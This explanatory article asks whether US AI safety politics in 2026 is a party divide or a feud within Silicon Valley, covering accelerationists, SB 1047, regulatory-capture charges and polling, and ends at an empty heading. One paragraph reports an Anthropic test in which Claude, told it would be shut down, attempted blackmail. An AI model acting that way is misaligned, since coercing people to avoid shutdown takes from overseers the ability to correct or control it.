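# Is AI safety a partisan issue or a conflict within Silicon Valley? What the answer means for coalitions

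## What do the two descriptions claim, and how could they be tested?

AI safety is work and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control over them. The worry behind it is catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a comparable disaster. By the November 2026 US elections, candidates were running advertisements about AI, technology investors were spending money to elect or defeat some of those candidates, and Congress and the states were arguing over who may regulate the technology. Some people who follow the argument describe it as a dispute between Democrats and Republicans, while others describe it as a quarrel among factions of the technology industry that cuts across both parties.

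The two descriptions sometimes appear in the same article. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) opened with a resignation at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a "long-running Silicon Valley debate".

Much of the legislative fight concerns preemption, a federal rule that blocks states from passing or enforcing their own laws on a subject. States such as New York and California have passed AI safety laws while Congress has mostly stalled, so preempting those laws without a federal standard to replace them would leave developers with few binding limits.

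Nearly all the evidence is limited because pollsters and politicians usually talk about AI in general, including jobs, electricity bills, children's use of chatbots and data centers. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* identifies local measures on data centers as the closest AI came to a direct vote in 2026, but a voter can oppose a data center without having an opinion about human extinction. Evidence that the parties agree or disagree about AI is therefore only indirect evidence that they agree or disagree about AI safety.

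### Three descriptions

In its strongest form, the partisan description claims that party membership has become the best single guide to where an American politician stands on AI: with plenty of exceptions, Democrats want limits and Republicans don't. Anusha Mathur sorted members of Congress by their public statements for NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* and concluded that one party "is simply far more pro-AI than the other". Republicans she interviewed agreed there was a rift and blamed Democrats' appetite for regulation. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, treats AI as an emerging subject of party conflict well beyond the United States.

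There is a plausible reason to expect this. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society told Mathur that AI threatens organized labor, that data centers damage the environment, and that technology executives have visibly aligned themselves with the Trump administration. Democrats wanted to protect unions and the environment and to oppose Trump before anyone asked them about AI. Republicans, similarly, already disliked regulation and wanted to stay ahead of China.

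According to the industry description, the real disagreement is among technologists and investors who know one another well and happen to be fighting through the political parties. Gizmodo's *There’s an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* describes two factions that split over whether to regulate AI. Each has its own super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One of OpenAI's founders and investors in the company finance one side's network, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic has given money to the other side. The technology critic Molly White, in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI*, said that the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

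A puzzle in Leicht's *The Devil You Know* favors the description of AI safety as a conflict within Silicon Valley. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, belongs to the tech right, a group of technology investors and executives who are allied with the administration and favor light regulation. He has repeatedly attacked AI safety advocates and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good and that was an early funder of AI safety work. Yet of the tech right's opponents, these are perhaps the least left-wing and the most pro-technology. If Sacks were fighting for his party, he would be expected to attack the unions first. Leicht offers an old Silicon Valley dispute as one explanation, but he also points to mistakes and hasty political alliances, so the puzzle doesn't settle the question.

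Many populists in both parties reject both accounts and prefer a third, the populist description, in which the conflict is between the public and the industry. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, found this view on the left and the right in the same week. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies complained that Trump's main AI adviser represented Big Tech against the president's own voters. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, defended the right of states to regulate. Stephen Bannon is a leading voice of the populist right, conservatives who distrust large technology companies and want limits on AI for the sake of workers, families or religion. He objected to giving "tech bros" a decade without regulation, as Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* recounts. People who hold the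 populist view care little which AI company wins its feud with the others.

The industry's answer, which Weigel took from a super PAC spokesman, is that populist distraction could hand the technology to China. The political scientist Kyle Saunders raises a more awkward objection in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, observing that critics of the industry on the left and right sound alike but propose different policies. Lina Khan, President Biden's chief antitrust enforcer at the Federal Trade Commission, sued to stop mergers. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has concentrated on the legal immunity of online platforms and on banning TikTok.

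The populist description also easily becomes the partisan one. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, told Weigel that the AI industry "controls this White House", which attacks both the industry and the other party.

In both the industry and the populist descriptions, AI is a cross-cutting issue, one that divides people within each party more than it divides the parties from each other. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Coming War Over AI Will Define The 2026 Midterms* (2025) describes splits in both parties' coalitions and in the industry. The companies' behavior can distinguish the two descriptions. Companies should be fighting one another over regulation if the industry description is right, but mostly on the same side if the populist one is.

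### How an issue becomes partisan

An issue that begins outside party conflict can become part of it. Carmines and Stimson (1986) named this process issue evolution in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, using racial desegregation as their case. Politicians in the two parties first move apart. Their votes and speeches act as party cues, which are signals from a party's leaders that show supporters which position is their party's. Voters then notice that the parties differ, and those who care about the issue begin to like one party more and the other less. Only then do the parties' supporters come to hold different views. This last step is called partisan sorting, in which positions on an issue come to match party membership.

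Voters must care about the issue as well as notice it. Salience is how much an issue matters to voters when they choose whom to vote for. A person may want strict limits on AI but never cast a vote because of it. Saunders points out that AI has ranked well below inflation, immigration and healthcare in polls of voters' priorities.

Carmines and Stimson compared votes in Congress from 1945 to 1980 with national surveys. In the 1940s Republicans were the more liberal party on desegregation. The Senate parties began to shift in 1959, after liberal Democrats replaced a group of northern Republicans. In a 1960 survey that asked which party was more likely to secure fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, about 23 percent named the Democrats, 21 percent named the Republicans, and 56 percent saw no difference. The public image of the parties changed around 1964, and their supporters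 kept moving apart through the 1970s, when race was no longer front-page news. Party supporters tended to follow changes in Senate voting after four years and changes in House voting after two.

When Carmines and Stimson included voters' feelings about the parties in their statistical model, the direct effect of congressional votes on voters' alignment fell to almost nothing. A split in Congress moved the public only to the extent that people noticed it and cared. A party divide over AI could therefore form in Washington without spreading to voters, and Carmines and Stimson think most issues do stay obscure.

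The evidence is thin. The study tested the theory on one issue, chosen because it was the most likely to realign the parties, and had to fill gaps between surveys. In an analysis of only the thirteen observations from independent surveys, votes in the two chambers together explained 28 percent of the variation in how supporters' alignment changed.

Saunders and Alan Abramowitz have also argued since 1998 that voters drive partisan sorting at least as much as party leaders do. In their account, once the parties were distinct enough to tell apart, voters with settled outlooks moved to whichever one matched them. If Carmines and Stimson are right, party leaders have real freedom to decide what AI will mean to their voters, whereas Saunders's view implies that voters' existing commitments on technology, regulation and work will have more influence.

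Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, looked for the start of this process in state legislatures. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed AI bills in three states. About 65 percent of the legislators preferred to start regulating AI rather than wait, with no significant difference by party. When asked how to regulate it, 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans chose formal government regulation over softer oversight.

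The bills followed the same pattern. In 2019, Illinois legislators of both parties agreed to require employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, a bloc of Republicans voted against an amendment that made some employers report applicants' race. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on party lines, but some of the Republicans who opposed it supported a 2022 bill restricting facial recognition. Insurers and civil rights groups had opposed each other over the insurance bill, while academics dominated the hearings on the facial recognition bill.

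Jacobson and colleagues conclude that partisanship depends on how sponsors define the problem, what tool they propose, who lobbies, and which established policy area the bill falls under. They also warn that early agreement may overstate the consensus, because Republicans may accept a weak rule to head off a stronger one while Democrats accept it as a first step. Only about 2 percent of the legislators they contacted responded, and they studied only bills that became law, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found a similar pattern in surveys from 2022 and 2023, with local officials of the two parties differing more on policy than on what they expected AI to do. Surveys will probably find more agreement on whether AI is worrying than on what government should do about it.

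### Four groups that may divide differently

If voters, officeholders, donors and advocates divide differently over AI safety, the issue may be partisan in some of these groups and not in others. The table lists what we should find in each group if a given description is correct.

| Group | Partisan description | Industry description | Populist description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Democrats and Republicans disagree about limits on AI, and the gap grows | Few voters recognize the factions; party gaps are small and salience is low | Majorities in both parties want limits and distrust the companies |
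| Officeholders | Bills and votes split by party | Members of both parties follow the faction that lobbies or funds them | Populists in both parties vote together, against their leaders if necessary |
| Donors and companies | Each camp gives to one party | Companies back opposing camps, and each camp gives to both parties | Companies unite against candidates who want limits |
| Advocates | Supporters of limits organize among Democrats, opponents among Republicans | Both sides draw on the same laboratories, investors and donors | Unions, churches and parents' groups cooperate across party lines and avoid the companies |

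Voters are the easiest group to misread, because surveys can measure their own positions, their view of the parties, or how much they care. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a September New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public wants limits and has learned which party offers them, but it is weak evidence about whether individual Democrats and Republicans want different rules. Democrats were certainly trying to teach voters which party offers limits. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) described $4 million of ads about AI against Republican House incumbents, which is a clear party cue.

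A single vote in Congress can mislead. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a ban on state AI laws, but a year later NOTUS found most members of Congress dividing along party lines. A test should therefore consider bill sponsorship, committee votes and public statements as well as final votes.

An investor who gives to Republicans may care more about taxes than about AI, so a one-sided pattern of giving is weaker evidence of a partisan split over AI than it seems. Primaries offer a better test because all the candidates belong to the same party, so party can't explain which side a donor takes. For example, super PACs on both sides of the AI dispute spent millions supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-sponsored the state's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for the House.

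Advocates can choose to look bipartisan, so a list of officers from both parties is weak evidence that the issue is nonpartisan. How a party treats advocates who break with its position is probably stronger evidence. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* describes Humans First, a conservative group with Tea Party roots that campaigns against data centers. Some conservative outlets disavowed it, and critics accused it of being a front for the left. If dissenters are usually treated this way, a party line exists even where many members privately disagree with it.

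Both descriptions can be true at once, but of different groups. Officeholders may divide by party while their voters share the same unease and the companies fight among themselves. Saunders makes a similar point when he says AI divides the elites within both parties and leaves open whether it divides the electorate. The descriptions can also be true at different times. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that much of the cooperation he saw when he arrived in Congress "ground to a halt" within three years. A dispute among technologists may have begun to divide the parties after a faction of the industry allied itself with a president and the president sent a cue. The dates matter because issue evolution predicts that order of events.

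According to Lawfare, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to Congress in 2023, and senators of both parties introduced AI bills together that year. In 2024, House leaders appointed a task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats. The Senate voted on state AI laws in July 2025. The super PAC Leading the Future launched that August and chose Bores as its first target in November. Anthropic announced a $20 million contribution to the opposing side in February 2026, and Bores lost his primary in June. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), but Trump kept the power to veto whatever they pass.

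## How did the dispute inside the technology industry begin, and who is on each side?

People in and around Silicon Valley were arguing about the dangers of advanced AI nearly two decades before Altman testified to Congress, and for most of that time neither political party took much notice.

### The safety side

Rationalists, an internet community devoted to clear reasoning and correcting cognitive biases, took up AI safety early. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the field to 2005, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, began to focus on the risks of AI. Wealthy technologists supported this work more or less as a financier supports the arts, and most of the people worrying about AI weren't building it.

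Effective altruists arrived at the same worry through charity. According to Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026), they first directed donations to the global poor, then came to think that AI could greatly improve human welfare or wipe people out. If so, anyone trying to do the most good would want to help steer it.

Some of them went to work at the laboratories. OpenAI opened in 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel among its backers, and declared in its 2018 charter that its primary duty was to humanity. A year later it created a for-profit arm to pay for training large models. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela helped build those models. According to Vox, they had earlier shared a group house with Holden Karnofsky, one of the creators of effective altruism, whom Daniela later married. In 2020 they concluded that Altman was putting speed ahead of safety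 and left with about 15 colleagues to found Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose rivalry extends to the 2026 elections, therefore began with some of the same people and much the same stated purpose.

According to Vox, Dario Amodei argues against rushing AI development because engineers train models on vast amounts of text instead of writing their rules line by line, and can't fully follow the reasoning that results. A powerful model could therefore acquire harmful aims without anyone noticing in time. He also fears that AI will let an untrained person engineer a virus, and that governments will use it for total surveillance and for armies that never refuse an order. If any of this happened on a large scale, there might be no chance to correct the mistake.

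His remedy is fairly modest. He wants government to require transparency now and add stronger rules if evidence of specific dangers accumulates. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban on advanced development, with military enforcement if necessary, and believes Anthropic will probably get everyone killed. The safety side includes both men, though its opponents sometimes describe it as a single bloc.

### The accelerationists

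Accelerationists believe AI should be developed as fast as possible, with few legal limits. In 2022, a group of mostly pseudonymous posters named this view effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a pun on effective altruism. Dodds's *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* identifies their leading writer, "Beff Jezos", as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer.

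The group's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, begins with the physical claim that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture and use up energy. It treats life, intelligence and markets as successive examples. It then argues that a population with more variety adapts faster, so a society that tries many things will find useful ones sooner. On this account, regulators see only part of society and work from simple models of it, and their rules slow progress by reducing variety.

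The last part of the argument doesn't depend on the physics. It is close to the older free-market view, which Dodds connects with Friedrich Hayek, that no central authority knows enough to direct an economy. The physics is much weaker support, because even if the universe favors whatever captures the most energy, people needn't want that, and the forms of intelligence that spread fastest may not be good for humans. The founders accept this possibility and say they have no particular allegiance to biological life. Andrew Critch, who runs an AI safety research company, told Dodds that many in e/acc either don't believe in the threat of extinction or "think that it's okay."

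Marc Andreessen gave the movement money and respectability. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. Andreessen argues that AI is code that people own and control. He calls it a category error to fear that AI will decide to kill us, because it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. He also asks what observation could show that this fear is wrong.

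This last question is a good one, but the first argument doesn't address Amodei's worry, which doesn't require AI to be alive, only that training produces behavior nobody intended. Vox describes an Anthropic experiment in which employees told the company's model, Claude, that they were going to shut it down, and Claude attempted blackmail. Researchers can't use an artificial test like this to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but they can use it to check part of the fear.

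Andreessen then turns to motives, using a story economists tell about Prohibition. Baptists wanted alcohol banned because they thought it was wicked, and bootleggers did because they profited from selling it illegally. In his version, the sincere believers in AI risk are the Baptists, and they provide cover for the bootleggers, companies that want protection from competitors. He also counts people paid as AI safety experts as bootleggers.

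In October 2023 he followed the essay with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which Fortune (2023) counted the words "We believe" 113 times. 404 Media singled out his claim that impeding AI's development "is a form of murder." He argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so whoever delays it is responsible for the people who die while waiting. Vox describes the wider accelerationist case similarly, citing the tens of millions of people with cancer and the 700 million in poverty.

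Both sides are therefore counting deaths, and a rough calculation shows why they disagree. Suppose delaying AI by a year means that 10 million people die whom AI would have saved. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 800. Counting future generations strengthens the case for delay. The 10 million figure is invented, and nobody knows how many lives a delay would lose or how much it would lower the risk. But an accelerationist who thinks extinction is a fantasy will find any delay indefensible, while someone who puts the risk at several percent will think a year's delay worthwhile, provided the year is used to make AI safer. Neither estimate of the risk depends on views about partisan issues such as taxes or abortion.

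Accelerationists ended up allied with Republicans, though their movement didn't lean that way at first. In an informal Twitter poll reported by The New Atlantis, effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right. But Andreessen's manifesto included a list of enemies, quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), that put "existential risk" beside sustainability, social responsibility and "trust and safety", the industry's term for moderating content. Conservatives already attacked most of these, so a Republican who had never thought about extinction could see AI safety as another cause of the same kind. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* links the manifesto to the industry's support for Trump.

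Leicht argues that party politics, along with an old Silicon Valley quarrel, explains why Sacks singles out effective altruists instead of the populists who worry about jobs and present harms. On this account, Sacks could safely attack effective altruists because none were Republican officeholders. If he had dismissed worries about jobs or children's mental health with the same contempt, powerful Republican lawmakers would have turned on him.

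### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Some of the directors had ties to effective altruism, and accelerationists blamed the dismissal on those ties. Within eight hours, according to Dodds, one young entrepreneur had called the dismissal the "doomer terrorist opening salvo". "Doomer" is the accelerationists' word for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Altman returned within days, and the directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats.

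Most of those involved give a different account from the popular story that a safety faction tried and failed to stop a reckless chief executive. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Altman disputed this description of him.

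The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's firing for OpenAI. By OpenAI's summary, it found a breakdown in trust and concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Fortune (2024) noted how little this settled, since the board had the discretion to fire Altman but his conduct "did not mandate removal." OpenAI also published only a summary, and it had an obvious interest in a finding that its products weren't the problem. Still, a person familiar with the old board's thinking similarly told Dodds that existential risk played little role and that the directors feared Altman was escaping their supervision. The company and someone close to the people who fired its chief executive both reject the safety explanation, so it is probably wrong, at least as the main one.

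That view isn't entirely wrong, though. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", as 97.9 WEVE reported, and he counted the safe creation of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at any task, among those goals. If a board exists to keep a dangerous technology under control, a chief executive who misleads it is a safety problem of a kind. In a deposition, Sutskever also recalled a proposal that same weekend for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He opposed it, other directors were more receptive, and practical obstacles ended the talks almost at once. An accelerationist could reasonably find this suspicious, but a board that had just removed its chief executive also had an ordinary reason to look for another.

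Sutskever left in May 2024 and later said he had a new vision better suited to a new company. Jan Leike, who had led the team working on control of future superhuman systems alongside Sutskever, left the same month, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Fortune (2024).

### California's SB 1047

The dispute reached the California legislature in early 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill's final text covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with expensive modifications of such models. Before training one, a developer would have to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass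 deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and take reasonable care to prevent this. Outside auditors would check compliance every year. The bill would also protect whistleblowers and let the state attorney general sue violators.

Democrats held large majorities in both chambers, so Republicans had too few seats to decide the outcome. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in September.

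| | For SB 1047 | Against SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic officeholders | Wiener; most Democrats in the legislature | Newsom; Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna in Congress |
| Prominent Trump supporters | Musk | Andreessen |
| AI companies | Anthropic, with reservations; Musk, who owned xAI | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Investment firms | None of comparable prominence | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
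| Researchers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Dan Hendrycks | Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun |

Party affiliation explains very little of the split in this table. Musk and Andreessen both endorsed Trump that July, but a month later they were on opposite sides of the bill. Lofgren and Khanna represented Silicon Valley, and Pelosi and Wiener both represented San Francisco.

But the companies didn't divide evenly. Anthropic first asked for changes, and Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though Anthropic wasn't certain. OpenAI wrote that the federal government should set such safety rules and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. With OpenAI, Google, Meta and the largest investors all opposed, the dispute over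 SB 1047 looks more like an industry with two dissenters than a civil war, which supports the populist description. But more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, so some of the division was between companies and their own staff.

Opponents saw the bill as the work of one network, and the newsletter From the New World, which campaigned against it, collects the evidence for that view. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and one critic quoted in the newsletter says the center drafted it "in all but name." The center had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the main funder associated with effective altruism. Outside sponsors often help draft California bills, so this was hardly scandalous, but it does suggest that a small group of technologists and donors started the fight.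 The newsletter also accuses supporters of shifting their argument from extinction to bioterrorism once they needed votes. A supporter might reply that bioterrorism had always been among the dangers.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, so he wasn't siding with the accelerationists. He objected that a threshold based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public false confidence. A year later he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill, which relied mainly on disclosure and had Anthropic's endorsement.

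### The charge of regulatory capture

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of the systems he was helping to build. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture occurs when a company or industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Sacks also said Anthropic was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups.

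Vox's explanation of the charge is that large laboratories can pay for safety tests and compliance staff more easily than startups can. The belief that AI is dangerous also helps large companies justify keeping their models secret, when releasing them openly would help competitors catch up. People made the same complaint about OpenAI in 2023, when Altman was telling senators that he wanted to work with government. The accusation shifted to Anthropic as OpenAI became more hostile to state regulation.

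Amodei answered in a public statement that October. He said that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, that harming them would make no sense, and that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also listed areas where Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration and said the company preferred a single federal standard.

Nobody can observe Anthropic's motives directly, but the two accounts imply different outcomes. If Sacks is right, the rules Anthropic favors should fall hardest on smaller competitors, and other large companies should welcome them. Neither has happened so far. SB 1047 and SB 53 both aimed at the largest developers, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 even though it would have given them the same protection from startups. Illinois passed its law on AI in job interviews in 2019, before Anthropic existed, so the company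 can hardly have started state AI regulation.

Some evidence supports the charge. Vox reports that Anthropic helped write the California and New York laws, and a company that helps write rules can make them resemble what it already does, leaving its rivals to pay for changes. Legislators could also lower the thresholds later. The charge would be much stronger if Anthropic lobbied for licenses that newcomers struggle to get, or fought rules that would cost it more than its rivals. Anthropic's reply would be stronger if it supported a rule that made it lose customers. A company can also support a law out of both self-interest and sincere belief, in which case its motive matters less than whether the law is good.

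The administration's quarrel with Anthropic soon moved beyond regulation. According to Vox, the Defense Department demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic let it use Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on Truth Social and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The government then put Anthropic on a national security blacklist and reached an agreement with OpenAI. A company that cared only about influence over government would probably have given in, but the refusal is weak evidence about whether Anthropic wants to burden startups.

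Trump's words also support the partisan description, because he called Anthropic left-wing, a clear party cue, whereas Sacks had accused it of a business strategy. But the breach wasn't permanent. On September 29, according to the Associated Press, Trump announced a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and Anthropic signed it, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

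### A family dispute?

Critics who study the present harms of AI have never accepted that these two camps cover the field. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former rationalist, told Dodds that the debate between effective altruists and accelerationists is "a family dispute" that omits algorithmic bias, discrimination and environmental damage. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White argues that both camps assume enormously powerful AI is close. One expects it to kill everyone and the other expects it to cure everything, so the artists and low-paid workers whom AI harms today seem unimportant to both. She also notes that both philosophies allow their followers to become very rich.

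White is right about the shared premise, and the biographies of the Amodeis and Altman support this. Her argument about interests is less decisive. A belief can be profitable and still be true, and the camps wanted different laws in California despite their common interest in building AI. Critch and Hendrycks are also exceptions to the claim that one worry crowds out the other, since both told Dodds that fair solutions to nearer problems are a necessary step toward preventing catastrophe.

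White's objection matters for coalitions, since someone who already thinks both camps are serving themselves won't join the safety side merely because it opposes Andreessen. A union or civil rights group may want to know what a safety law would do for its members before it cares who wins a dispute between billionaires.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Hendrycks gave Dodds another view of the industry, that competition would determine what the companies did and that their ideologies "don't really matter that much." His view gained some support in February 2026, when Anthropic abandoned its pledge to stop training more powerful models if it could no longer understand and control them. The company cited competitive pressure and the lack of government action. It also said it needed to stay at the frontier to study the most dangerous systems, an argument that would justify keeping up with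 almost any rival.

If competition prevents restraint, companies might accept limits that applied to everyone, and in 2026 some of their people began to ask for such limits. Employees of rival firms signed "Pacing the Frontier", a joint call to pace AI development. In September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed independent evaluators working inside the companies, then industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and finally cooperation among governments. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever others did. Musk posted "Dario is right." Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI.

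Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He was defending each company's right to decide for itself, a milder position than Andreessen's view that delay is a form of murder.

The old division therefore describes the industry badly on the question of speed. Altman, whose dismissal accelerationists had treated as an act of war, was now agreeing with the man who left his company because it moved too fast. It is less clear that they agree about law, since an executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still not want state legislatures to have the power to require it. OpenAI's investors and Anthropic were still on opposite sides of the super PAC fight over whether to override state AI laws.

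Andreessen's 2023 essay also contains an explanation for the new agreement. He warned that talk of AI risk would end in "the formation of a cartel", and discussions among the leaders of a few large companies about how fast to go are roughly what he had in mind. A safety advocate would see the same event as competitors escaping a race that none of them could leave on its own. The details of any agreement should help show which reading is right. Limits that bind only the most powerful models, with evaluators who can publish what they find, would mostly restrain the companies that signed. Limits that fell on firms trying to catch up would support Andreessen's reading.

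## Do Republican and Democratic voters disagree about AI risk?

Republican and Democratic voters disagree about AI risk, but only moderately. On most poll questions in 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans, by 7 to 30 percentage points, though majorities of both parties often took the same side. As recently as 2024, Republicans were the more worried party. Very few voters in either party name AI as their most important issue.

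### What voters in each party think

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It surveyed 3,488 adults on June 22–28, 2026, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited, counting independents who lean toward a party as its members. Only about one in ten in either party was more excited than concerned. Because the question covers concern of any kind, respondents could be worried about anything from extinction to a child cheating on homework.

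The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) asked questions closer to AI safety. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, October 8, 2026) reported that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. About eight in ten adults, including majorities in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This result may overstate support for AI safety, because the question mentioned no trade-offs and few people would say that human control is unimportant.

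Small gaps between the parties can arise by chance. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, with a margin of error of 4.7 points for Republicans and 4.3 for Democrats. The margin for the difference between them is √(4.7² + 4.3²), or about 6.4 points, so a 5-point gap in a poll of that size may be noise, but a gap of 11 points or more is probably real. Pew's 7-point gap comes from a larger sample, and Pew treats it as real.

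The partisan gap is wider on regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, and 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8 percent said it had done too much. According to The Brighter Side's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans of those surveyed said "too little". Even among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43 percent wanted more regulation.

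Requiring a safety review before a company releases a new model is much closer to what AI safety advocates want than regulation in general is. *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why*, an analysis by the consultancy Penta, cites a 12-point gap between the parties in support for such a review, a figure from the AI Policy Institute reported by NBC News. The institute advocates stricter oversight of AI, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. Penta also omits the level of support in each party, which matters a lot.

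Most Democrats and most Republicans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew's June survey, 75 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans predicted fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. Democrats and Republicans seem to differ more in how much they worry about losing their own jobs. Penta cites a 14-point gap on that question in a Reuters/Ipsos poll.

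AI safety advocates have persuaded the fewest people about extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33 percent of Americans saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, including 40 percent of Democrats, 34 percent of independents and 24 percent of Republicans. But 73 percent, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Many more people therefore already agree with advocates who talk about cyberattacks than with those who talk about extinction.

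A third of the public is still a remarkable number for a risk this extreme, and people may support precautions without thinking disaster likely. In September, Politico asked more than 2,000 adults to imagine that they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 62 percent said they would stop, including 66 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans. It is probably more surprising that 38 percent said they would carry on. Wilkins concludes that an anti-AI presidential candidate would easily beat a pro-AI one. That goes far beyond the evidence, because Politico asked what one developer should do after seeing warning signs, and someone could answer "stop" while believing that no such signs exist.

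Data centers divide the parties more than the other topics do, at least when the question is general. In early September, the New York Times and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters whether they supported or opposed building data centers for AI in the United States. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that 61 percent were opposed. Trump's 2024 voters split almost evenly, with 49 percent in support and 47 percent opposed, while 75 percent of Democratic voters were opposed. Water and the environment were the biggest worry for 32 percent, and 18 percent cited a general distrust or dislike of AI.

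### How large is a 12-point gap?

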